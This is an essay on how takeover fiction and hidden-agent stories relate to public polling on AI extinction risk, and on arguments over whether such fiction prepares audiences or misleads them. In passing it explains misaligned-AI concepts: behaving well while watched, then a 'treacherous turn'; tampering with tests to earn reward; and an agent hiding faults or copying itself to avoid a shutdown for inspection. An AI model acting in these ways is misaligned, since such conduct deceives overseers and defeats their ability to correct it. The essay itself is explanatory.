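# How speculative fiction shapes public beliefs about AI and takeover by hidden agents

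## Stories of machine takeover and hidden enemies, and what the public believes now

Speculative fiction is set in a world that differs from ours by some invented technology, being or event, and science fiction is the largest part of it. Since the nineteenth century, writers have told takeover stories, in which machines, or other non-human or foreign agents, gain control over human society. This is one of the genre's most durable plots. In the 2020s, some computer scientists and heads of AI companies began to warn that real AI systems could do something similar. This has given some practical importance to the old literary question of how these stories have affected the public's response to such warnings.

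### Two families of takeover story

In some takeover stories, the conflict is open. Samuel Butler, in his newspaper letter "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), predicted that machines would evolve past their makers and called for war on the machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", factory-made workers rise up and kill almost everyone. In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors.

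In the other family, hidden-agent stories, nobody recognises the invaders at first because they pass as humans, allies or ordinary tools. The creature in John W. Campbell's "Who Goes There?" (1938) copies the men of an Antarctic research station one by one. In Robert Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters* (1951), parasites ride on people's backs, under their clothes, and control them. In Jack Finney's *The Body Snatchers* (1955), duplicates grown from pods replace the residents of a small Californian town.

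Characters in an open-revolt story know who the enemy is, and the uncertainty is whether they can win. In a hidden-agent story, people might win easily if they knew whom to fight, so the plot is about detecting the enemy. The characters can err by trusting a duplicate or by turning on a friend who was human all along.

Stories about machines that gain control without anyone noticing combine the themes of machine takeover and hidden enemies. In an early example, Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that plan the world economy quietly sideline the people who oppose them. Such a machine can pass as the useful tool people already take it to be, so it doesn't need to look human.

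### What an AI agent is, and why a takeover might be concealed

That last kind of story comes closest to what some AI researchers worry about. Their concern involves AI agents and misaligned AI. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser or a computer. For example, an agent might book a flight by searching the airlines' sites, comparing fares, filling in the forms and paying, whereas a chatbot that only suggests a cheap flight is not acting as an agent. A misaligned AI is one whose behaviour serves aims its developers or users did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. Developers train these systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, which may differ from the behaviour they wanted. A system rewarded when a program passes a set of tests, for instance, may learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing good programs.

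Developers check AI systems by watching how they behave, and retrain or withdraw a system if they dislike what they see. The argument for concealment is that a misaligned system capable of predicting this would behave well for as long as people were watching and able to intervene, because doing so would help it keep its aims and stay in use. A well-aligned system would behave well too, so developers couldn't tell the two apart by this test. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the moment when a misaligned system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

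AI agents could also gain control without any strategy, through many small acts of delegation that were each sensible at the time. They work fast and in large numbers, using passwords and permissions people have given them, and nobody reads everything they do. Both arguments are about what could happen, not how likely it is.

### What Americans say about AI and human survival

Pollsters have mostly skipped these distinctions and asked whether AI might destroy humanity. At least four have asked Americans a version of that question since late May 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll for the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports results from one that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say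 AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports results from the newest, by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos.

| Poll | Date and sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First (The Blaze) | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults, online | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
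| | | AI poses a significant risk of this | 20% |
| | | AI poses a moderate risk of this | 26% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; adults nationwide | Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| | | Somewhat concerned | 35% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | October 2026; adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

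The last two polls came out within about a week of each other, so the gap between them comes mainly from wording, not a change in opinion. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about human survival, while the figure in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, which asked about "high risk", was 33%. Quinnipiac's respondents only had to be "somewhat concerned" that future systems "could potentially" threaten survival. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly agree to that, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. "High risk" is closer to a judgement of likelihood and sets a higher bar. Counting only Quinnipiac's "very concerned" respondents lowers its figure to 38% and removes most of the gap.

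Neither result includes a timeframe for the catastrophe, so respondents also had to assume one. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities re-ran and extended a YouGov poll with 2,444 US adults in April 2023, it addressed this by asking about extinction within 10 years and within 50.

News coverage may also account for some of these results. Three of the four polls date from September and October 2026, when AI danger was leading the news. The Blaze reported that current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic had just warned that AI could kill everyone, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. Quinnipiac introduced its results by citing recent warnings about "rogue AI agents".

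People outside the United States share this worry. Public First polled more than two thousand people in each of six countries (Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States). IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, says that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, while between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12% thought destruction almost certain, compared with 17% in the United States.

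### Which danger people have in mind

People worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about machines taking over for themselves. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll from the same September in which most Americans were worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about what people will do with them.

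In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, extinction ranked below every other risk that the report lists. Of those polled, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, and 54% of greater economic inequality. In addition, 62% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. This loss of ability is probably the item closest to a quiet takeover by delegation, without battles or robots.

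People also may not hold the belief in extinction very firmly. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters called it likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of the sample thought AI could well end humanity but didn't rank it as important. Perhaps they feel helpless, or perhaps the answer is easy to give and they have never acted on it. In an undated poll by YouGov, a large online polling firm, 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. If a quarter of the public will say this about aliens, some of the people who say it about AI must also be answering without much conviction.

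Far fewer people name AI when they have to choose among dangers. YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. In the American version, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. YouGov ran that version in August 2025, before the alarms of the following year.

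### How opinion has moved since 2023

YouGov has tracked opinion by repeatedly asking Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults chose one of the two most worried answers (YouGov, 2023). That November, 43% of 1,989 adults did (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of 1,110 adults surveyed in late November and early December 2024 were very or somewhat concerned. By mid-2025, YouGov was reporting that concern had risen since March of that year.

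After the chatbot ChatGPT made AI a household subject at the end of 2022, fear that AI could end humanity fell for about two years and then returned unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

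This makes the rise hard to explain by films. Liberals and conservatives grew up with the same Terminator, and in 2023 they gave nearly the same answers. The difference since then has been political. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to The Blaze. Voters often adopt the views of politicians they trust, which would produce a split like this one. The split does not appear in every answer, though. In the Politico poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and the two sides differed only over "significant risk", chosen by 17% on the right and 26% on the left.

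Early in 2026, YouGov also asked the question without naming AI, and 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Some of them were probably thinking of AI and others of nuclear weapons, but much of the fear seems to be about technology in general.

Britain has a longer polling series. In 2016, more than thirty years after *The Terminator* came out, just 5% of Britons put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). The ten-point rise in the title came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release and a public statement in which senior figures in the field ranked the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

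### Before ChatGPT: eight narratives and a shelf of films

The best earlier baseline is a 2019 British survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal. It presented the public with eight common narratives about AI, in four pairs of a hope and a matching fear: longer life and the loss of humanity, ease and obsolescence, gratification and alienation, and dominance and uprising (the takeover story). *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a strong majority of the eight drew more concern than excitement. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports only two exceptions, one of them the idea that AI will make life easier. Since four of the narratives were hopeful, at least two of the hopes must have worried people more than they excited them. British unease about AI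 in 2019 was therefore fairly general and extended well beyond fear of an uprising.

Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, so about four in five had seen at least one. In another survey they cite, 58% said they get information about AI from films, television and social media, but this figure doesn't separate film and television from social media.

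Yet Americans who had seen these films were optimistic about AI soon afterwards. Kelley and colleagues also cite a 2018 Gallup survey in which 76% expected AI to have a positive impact on their lives. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked a slightly different question and found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. The difference in wording is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. Exposure to the films was already near its maximum in 2016, so it can't have risen enough to explain the change either. The films may still have influenced opinion indirectly, by leaving people with a picture of AI that the news later brought back to mind.

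People who worry about AI also seem to know it from more than films. In YouGov's undated poll, 63% of those who use AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never use them. MarketingProfs reports 49% among people who say they know a great deal about AI, 13 points above the public as a whole. These are correlations, and frequent users may differ from other people in age, politics or how much AI news they read. Professional knowledge, by contrast, seems to go with less concern. Brauner and colleagues had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rate 71 short scenarios, including "AI considers humans as a threat", and overall the experts saw lower risks and greater benefits.

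### Three views of what the stories do

Polls of this kind cannot show how much the stories contribute to these beliefs, because almost everyone has seen the films and hardly anyone is left for comparison. There are three main views. The first is that takeover stories prepare people to recognise a real danger sooner and take it more seriously. The second is that the stories teach people the wrong danger, so they watch for armies of robots or for impostors while the actual trouble arrives in some other form. The third is that fiction gets blamed for fears that come from the news, distrust of companies or the technology itself. Evidence could settle the disagreement, at least partly. The first two views can be right only if stories change beliefs for longer than an evening. If they do, it matters whether the stories describe the danger correctly, and whether an audience raised on hidden enemies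 gets better at finding real ones or merely accuses more innocent people. It also matters how speculation about an AI takeover spreads beyond the page or screen, and whether the governments said to have acted on a film or a book really did so.

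## The view that stories prepare people for real dangers

People who think stories prepare the public claim that a story makes an idea familiar before anyone needs it. They don't usually claim that novelists can predict the future. A reader of *The Body Snatchers* has already spent a few evenings imagining that a helpful neighbour might not be what he seems. If an engineer later reports that an AI system behaves well only while people are watching, that reader can ask whether the report is true without first having to get over the strangeness of the idea.

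Some people who hold this view focus mainly on how stories affect those who make and regulate technology. An article in Stuff (2026) argues that popular stories shape what scientists, policymakers and funders find plausible and what they fear. The Conversation's *Sci-fi movies are the secret weapon* recommends films such as *Jurassic Park* to inventors who want to behave responsibly.

Psychologists have a more general version of this view, in which frightening fiction works like play. In *Pandemic practice*, Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues (2020) compare it to the play-fighting of young animals, who practise for dangerous fights at little risk. On this account, a story's details needn't be accurate. Someone watching a zombie film still sees institutions fail and strangers decide whether to help each other, as they might in a real disaster.

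The argument has four steps:

1. People discount dangers they cannot picture.
2. A story supplies the picture, and holds people's attention for longer than an argument would.
3. The picture comes back to mind when something similar happens in the world.
4. People who remember it pay attention sooner and take the danger more seriously.

If any of these steps fails, the story prepares nobody, however well the others hold up.

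### What a novel can do that an essay can't

Max Harms gives the fullest defence of the first two steps in his essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*. Harms is a novelist and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He posted the essay on the day he published *Red Heart* (2025), a novel about China and artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work).

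Harms begins with the conjunction fallacy, a common error in which people find a detailed claim more believable than a general one that includes it. For example, "an AI system will escape from a laboratory by bribing a technician" may sound more likely than "an AI system will escape from a laboratory", but it can't be, because every escape by bribery is also an escape. Harms suggests that people take detail as a sign that the speaker has dealt with the real world, so a well-written novel feels true even to readers who know it isn't.

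This supports the idea that people discount what they cannot picture, but it makes stories look like a less reliable remedy. If detail persuades people through an error in judgment, a vivid story will raise their belief in an imaginary danger as easily as in a real one. Having a picture also doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since very few Britons ranked AI among the most likely causes of extinction in 2016, long after *The Terminator*. Someone who thinks stories prepare people could reply that ChatGPT gave people their first reason to recall the picture, but the polls fit equally well with the news alone having raised concern.

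Harms makes a stronger case that stories hold people's attention. He notes that a reader may finish a long thriller in a couple of days, but few people ever finish dense non-fiction of the same length. He has met many laypeople who read all of *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development written as a story, but would never have finished a technical paper half as long. Films reach even more people. An essay in American Scientist (2019) observed that more people have seen *Iron Man* than will ever read a scientific journal. But none of this shows what the audience focused on, since someone can follow a thriller closely and remember mainly the chases.

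Stories may also make people less defensive. While writing *Red Heart*, Harms found he could voice several kinds of Chinese communist and try out their ideas without wanting to refute them, since they were only characters. A reader of a political essay may treat its author as an opponent and become more hostile. Harms adds that politics matters less to people when they choose a novel than when they choose an argument to read. If he is right, this could matter a good deal in the United States, where liberals and conservatives have moved apart on AI since 2023 and may no longer trust the same experts.

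Harms also values the author's freedom to set the facts. Researchers disagree over whether some current AI models really seek power or are only playing a role, but a novelist can decide which is true in the story and explore the consequences.

How well a story prepares people depends partly on whether they already accept that the danger is real. Few people doubt that pandemics happen, so a film can start from an outbreak and help viewers think through what would follow. Much of the dispute about AI takeover is over whether it could happen at all. Readers who accept a scheming machine for the sake of the plot learn what such a machine might do, but they get no new reason to expect one.

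Harms concedes much of this. He calls all of these powers, except possibly lower defensiveness, "dual-use", meaning that they spread falsehood as well as truth. As an example, he recalls confidently telling a stranger at a party that the Disney corporation doesn't own Disney World, because he had read a science fiction novel in which it didn't and remembered this as a fact. He thinks the risk is greatest in fields where the audience has little experience, such as AI, and that almost no existing fiction is grounded in current AI technology. So his case is mainly about what a careful novelist could achieve, and it gives much less support to the claim that the takeover stories people already know have prepared them.

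### Whether the story comes back to mind

The physicist Leo Szilard is probably the best example of someone recalling a story when it mattered. He had read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), which introduced the term "atomic bomb", and by his own account it impressed him greatly, though he regarded it as only fiction. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms. According to Harms, this reminded Szilard of the novel and drove him to prove Rutherford wrong. Szilard later said he wanted to keep his patent on the chain reaction secret because, having read Wells, he knew what it would mean.

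Szilard's case has all four steps, including the serious attention at the end. But he was a physicist who could work out for himself whether Wells's idea was feasible. Many other people read the novel and did nothing about atomic bombs, and we know about Szilard because he was the exception.

Ordinary viewers also connect stories with events. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, the nearly decade-old pandemic film *Contagion* became one of the most streamed films in America. This fits poorly with the preparation view, because these viewers chose the film after the danger had arrived, so it may have helped them make sense of the pandemic but not notice it.

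People can also recognise their situation in a film without learning how to deal with it. In *Catharsis Through Cinema*, an Italian interview study of people who watched such films during the pandemic, one viewer found that some scenes looked exactly like her own life. Some participants watched to understand what was happening but didn't believe they could learn anything that would help them manage.

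### Readers who say a novel changed their minds

For AI, most of the evidence is testimony. Harms reports that several people working on AI safety credit his earlier novel *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the danger. One reader replied to his essay that the trilogy containing the novel was a major reason they became concerned. They said the books had made a few concepts easier to grasp, which led them to the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who described the "treacherous turn". Cases like this are the most favourable version of what Harms has in mind, because the fiction introduces readers to the argument instead of replacing it.

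Many more such reports concern *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of AI takeover. Harms names three AI researchers who have called it central to their involvement. Another commenter on Harms's essay recalls that at a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, a group looked for a question that would divide them in half, and the first that worked was whether they were there because of this book.

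That is an impressive result for fan fiction, but the book is an odd example of preparation, because it is about a boy who applies the scientific method to magic and it hardly mentions AI. Its readers seem to have found an author and a community they liked, and then heard about AI from them. A story can recruit people this way without giving them any picture of the danger. Harms himself doubts that the book did more for the movement than Yudkowsky's essays. He came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and when other people tell him how they got involved, he sees no clear tendency towards either the book or the essays.

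The main weakness of this testimony is that readers unmoved by a story don't write to its author. Suppose ten thousand people read a novel about AI and twenty tell the author it changed their lives. The author would receive the same twenty letters if the other 9,980 readers had become slightly more careful, if they had felt nothing, or if half of them had decided the subject was silly. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to survey all the readers and compare them with similar people who hadn't read the book.

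It is also hard to know what the twenty would have done otherwise. People who pick up a novel about machine intelligence are already more interested in the subject than most, and some of them would have found Bostrom's work anyway. Harms likewise wonders whether his own love of *Dune* and his later interest in superintelligence come from the same inborn disposition.

One of his readers thinks the bias runs the other way, because serious people are embarrassed to admit that a film or novel influenced them and prefer to credit a scientific paper. This is plausible, and would mean the letters understate the effect. Either way, the letters show that fiction sometimes brings people to AI safety, but not how often. Even a few talented recruits may make a difference to a small research field, but the letters are very little evidence about whether stories prepare a whole population.

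### Film fans in the pandemic

Scrivner and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of this view in a real emergency. In April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, they recruited 322 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 310 for the analysis.

Participants rated how much they liked various kinds of film. The researchers combined three of these (zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films) into what they called "prepper" genres, because all three show a society in chaos. This makes the study unusually relevant here, since alien-invasion films are takeover stories. Participants also rated their agreement, on seven-point scales, with statements about how they were coping and how well they had prepared. From the answers the researchers built three measures:

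- distress, such as anxiety, irritability and poor sleep;
- positive resilience, such as still finding things to enjoy;
- preparedness, such as having seen the pandemic coming and having bought supplies early.

Fans of the prepper genres reported slightly less distress and slightly more preparedness, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, personality and enjoyment of films in general. Their positive resilience was not significantly higher. Horror fans also reported less distress but felt no better prepared. People who had seen several films about pandemics felt better prepared than people who had seen none.

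Feeling prepared went with watching films about social collapse, which most resembled the emergency. This is what we would expect if stories prepare people for real dangers. If stories only toughened people up, horror of any kind should have worked just as well.

The effects are small, though. The coefficient linking prepper films to preparedness is 0.11, so two people four points apart in enthusiasm for the films would differ on average by less than half a point in preparedness. The statistical evidence isn't strong either. If there were no real link, chance would produce a result at least this strong about once in seventy tries for preparedness (p = .014) and once in thirty-three for distress (p = .030). But the researchers compared two groups of genres on three outcomes, which gave them six chances of a lucky result. A strict correction for this would lower the threshold for significance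 from .05 to about .008, and neither finding would meet it.

This study also relied on people's own reports of how prepared they were. It did not check their supplies at home or whether they caught the virus less often. Fans of survival films may have rated themselves as more prepared because they like to think of themselves as survivors.

Even if the fans were better prepared, the films may not have been the cause. Someone who already worries about disasters might both stock up on tinned food and enjoy films about disasters. The researchers adjusted for personality using a ten-question test, which can't rule this out. In Nautilus' *Horror Fans Have More Fun During a Pandemic*, Scrivner acknowledges that he and his colleagues did not design the study to test causation and can't promise that watching a zombie series will help anyone through the next pandemic.

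Further studies could have settled some of these doubts. PsyPost's *Horror fandom linked to reduced psychological distress amid the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) reports that Scrivner was planning a study of why horror fans coped better and had already launched one, in several cultures, on whether they followed rules such as distancing and wearing masks. The study of rule-following would have come closer to measuring behaviour. No published replication of the original finding seems to exist, although later work such as *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, a theoretical paper on why people enjoy horror, cites it as support.

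### From attention to action

The last step of the argument, from remembering a story to taking a danger seriously, has the least support. In his doctoral dissertation, Scrivner describes another survey from the pandemic, about morbid curiosity, the tendency to seek out information about dangerous things. Morbidly curious people wanted to watch pandemic films more than usual and to see photographs of what the virus does to the body. But they felt no more threatened by the virus than other people did, and they were no more interested in practical matters such as policy, death rates and official advice on avoiding infection. The people who wanted that information were those who felt threatened. The evidence is indirect, because Scrivner measured a personality trait and not a history of watching films, but it suggests that people can have an appetite for frightening stories without a serious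 interest in the danger.

In 2011 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried to use fiction to get people ready for real emergencies. It published a blog post on how to prepare for a zombie apocalypse, with the usual advice to pack an emergency kit and make a plan. On the web page CDC's *Zombie Preparedness*, Ali Khan, who directed the agency's emergency preparedness office, says that anyone equipped for zombies will also be ready for a hurricane, a pandemic, an earthquake or a terrorist attack. According to *Zombies Gone Viral*, the agency's yearly preparedness campaign normally attracted little interest, but nearly 5 million people viewed this post.

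Kruvand and Bryant (2015), in *Zombie Apocalypse*, asked whether that popularity could lead to knowledge and action. *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign* describes another team's experiment on the question. The team randomly assigned young adults to read either a humorous message with the CDC's zombies or a serious one, in either a social or a traditional media format. Because the readers didn't choose their own version, the experiment avoids the main problem with the study of film fans. In a summary for the National Communication Association, the researchers praise the campaign's reach but report "a more concerning side" for anyone who wants to persuade people to prepare, since the zombies attracted attention more effectively than they prompted action.

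This experiment is also an imperfect test of the preparation view. A joke in a blog post doesn't absorb people as a good novel does, and the humour may have led readers to think they needn't take the advice seriously. A grim, realistic film might prepare people better. Still, the experiment shows that the size of an audience is poor evidence that its members are prepared.

### Would realistic stories about AI reduce the risk?

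People who worry about AI have argued online over whether to commission such a film or novel. Supporters think the subject suits popular entertainment because it has overconfident scientists, a near-future disaster, and a conflict between hawks and doves. They also hope fiction can give people an intuition for how alien a machine's thinking might be, which is hard to convey in a factual description.

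Some objections are practical. Very few stories find a large audience, and those that do are mostly lucky, so the famous successes make the strategy look more promising than it is. One sceptic thought fiction too abstract to persuade many people and suggested a documentary series on real accidents, such as a driverless lorry hitting a family car. Another option was to wait for such accidents and let the news report them. Polls since 2023 give this objection some support, since opinion moved most after real products and public warnings.

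Another objection is that a realistic story could make the danger worse. Developers train AI models on large amounts of text, including fiction, and a model might learn from a takeover story how an AI is supposed to behave. In Gwern Branwen's story "It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World" (2022), an AI system comes across writing about rogue AI and begins to act the part. If that can happen outside fiction, an author who wants to warn people about AI has to consider that AI models may learn a different lesson from the book than human readers do.

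## The view that stories teach people the wrong danger

Harms admits that fiction spreads falsehood as well as truth. Some critics think it has spread mostly falsehood about AI, though they disagree about what the truth is. Those who fear an AI takeover complain that films mislead people about how one would happen, while those who find a takeover far-fetched complain that films draw attention to it and away from the more mundane harm AI is already doing.

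Between them, critics who hold this view argue that audiences treat fictional events as evidence, picture the wrong kind of machine, and neglect harm that is already happening. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

### Invented events as evidence

The best-known argument against reasoning from stories comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own fan fiction later drew people into AI safety. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, a short entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts his essays, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls that when he brought up advanced AI, the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

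Few of them thought the films were prophecies. As he points out, nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the Terminator films. These people treated the story more like a historical precedent. When he asked them to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they answered that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

A real precedent is evidence of a danger because it happened. If three of the ten cities that hired mercenaries were then sacked by them, an eleventh city could use that record to estimate its own risk. *The Terminator* includes a war because the plot needed one, and the film could have been made whether the real chance of such a war was one in two or one in a billion. Evidence for a claim has to be more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, but Čapek had already written about a robot revolt by 1920, when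 nobody could have built the robots.

Even a large collection of stories is a skewed sample. Yudkowsky, borrowing an example from Nick Bostrom, notes that films hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and nobody left to fight back. That may be much more likely than heroes repelling an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Readers also remember authors' correct guesses more readily than their wrong ones. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay lists Jules Verne's trip to the Moon and Arthur C. Clarke's satellites as correct guesses, and space pirates navigating by slide rule as a wrong one.

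Yudkowsky also objects that a story has to present one definite course of events. He jokingly writes a scene whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%, which would be unreadable as a novel. Authors therefore choose specific details, and audiences refer to all of them together by a short name such as "*The Matrix*". Someone who asks whether AIs will keep us in capsules has skipped the question of why this possibility deserves attention ahead of countless others. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. He estimates that the capsule scenario would require about 100 bits, 98 of them needed just to single it out as worth considering.

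People who start from one story then overlook other questions. Those who start from *The Matrix* ask who would win the war, but not how many different kinds of mind an AI might have. Yudkowsky once made a similar mistake. In a discussion of brain implants, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel whose implants hadn't made him very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the man was fictional.

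### Why detail persuades when it should not

The table uses invented odds to illustrate the problem with detailed stories. It starts with a 10% chance that an AI system will some day cause a catastrophe, then adds the plot of *The Terminator* one piece at a time, with odds for each piece.

| Claim | Chance of the added detail | Probability of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes a catastrophe | | 10% |
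| and it is a military system | 1 in 5 | 2% |
| and it does so by starting a nuclear war | 1 in 2 | 1% |
| and it then hunts the survivors with robots | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |

Each row is a special case of the row above, so it cannot be more probable. But people often find a scenario more believable as details are added, which is the conjunction fallacy that Harms described.

This can mislead people in either direction. A viewer who gives the full plot a 5% chance has overestimated its probability by a factor of 50. A sceptic who stops worrying about AI because the plot seems ridiculous has ruled out 0.1 of the original 10 percentage points and ignored the other 9.9.

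The same caution applies to forecasts in story form. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he criticises for presenting disaster as almost certain. He argues that both depend on a chain of three claims, that AI will rapidly improve itself, that this will produce superintelligence, and that the superintelligence will be misaligned and lethal. He then examines each claim separately, which is a sensible way to read any detailed scenario, whether or not the reader ends up a sceptic, because good storytelling doesn't make a weak claim more likely to be true.

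### Possibility without probability

The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that a story can show readers a possibility without being evidence that it is likely. Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, made this distinction in the title of a 2010 post, "Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight", which LessWrong's *Fiction (Topic)* lists next to Yudkowsky's essay. A novel can make readers aware of a danger they had not thought of, even if it is useless for judging how likely that danger is.

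In Asimov's stories, robots may not harm humans or, through inaction, let them come to harm. One reader who commented on the essay realised that robots that followed this rule literally would have to lock everyone in padded cells to protect them from rock-climbing and ice cream. When the reader later came across warnings about AI, the warnings didn't sound crazy. The reader could check the reasoning even though Asimov had given no evidence that anyone would build such robots.

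This kind of checking seems essential. The philosopher Todd Jones observes that beliefs picked up from fiction lack the kinds of justification most of our beliefs have. A reader who wants to rely on one has to find support for it elsewhere.

Another commenter under the essay defends reading more science fiction. The commenter suggests that people who have read none tend to imagine the future as the present with jetpacks, because they haven't read a hundred different versions of it. Yudkowsky doesn't reject fiction either, and the forum's page on the subject quotes him as saying that "fiction conveys experience". On this view, problems arise when people know only one story about AI, which for much of the public is probably *The Terminator*.

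The criticism is logically sound, but it is hard to tell how much harm the error does. Yudkowsky relied on his own conversations and on experiments in which briefly seeing a word changed people's estimates. Other researchers have since failed to replicate some well-known results of that kind. One reader complained that he didn't estimate how often people commit the fallacy or how much it harms them.

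### Malice, bodies and consciousness

Most researchers who worry about AI takeover don't expect the machines to hate anyone. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a service running, and its engineers plan to switch the agent off for an inspection, which would interrupt the service. If the agent is capable enough and has no other aim, it has a reason to hide faults from the engineers or copy itself to another computer, even though it has no feelings about them. Bostrom has argued that machines with very different goals would share a few intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

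The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has complained about news reports that illustrate these dangers with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. The institute worries that machines will become very good at pursuing goals that differ from ours. To do so, they would need an internet connection but no body. Its list of myths about AI includes the fear that machines will turn evil or become conscious.

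The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) also describes the Terminator as the "image of choice" for many British news outlets covering AI safety. Britain's national academy of sciences produced this report with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and it traces the popular picture of AI to the needs of storytelling:

- People take humans as the model of an intelligent being, and imagine machines doing human jobs.
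- Films need bodies on screen, and a robot played by an actor is easy to identify with.
- Conflict holds an audience, while a world where nothing goes wrong is dull.
- Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, so the Terminator series has gone on shaping the public's idea of AI since 1984.

The reasons stories favor aggressive humanoid machines have nothing to do with how AI works. The Royal Society's press release *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) notes that Japanese fiction more often makes the machine a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon. This difference suggests that the aggressive humanoid is not a considered forecast, because a forecast ought to turn up wherever people write about intelligent machines.

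A wrong picture of the danger could mislead people. Someone who expects hostility may trust an assistant because it is polite. Someone looking out for robots may pay no attention to software that holds a company's passwords. Someone who thinks a takeover requires consciousness will be reassured to hear that AI systems aren't conscious, even though a chess program can beat a person without experiencing anything.

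It is less clear whether many people make these mistakes. The Royal Society report summarises four workshops with more than 150 experts, held between May 2017 and May 2018, and doesn't claim to be a systematic review. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, records similar complaints from experts. One of them named the Pinocchio story as one of the two main plots about AI, with Commander Data from *Star Trek* as the example. These complaints don't show that the public believes the plots, though experts may well be tired of them. Polls suggest that Americans have a more varied set of fears, and that they worry more about people misusing AI than about machines acting for themselves.

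Defenders of the stories can also point out that many fictional machines aren't malicious. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to protect people end up restricting nearly everything they do. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), the central computer seizes power because it concludes that this will keep humanity safe.

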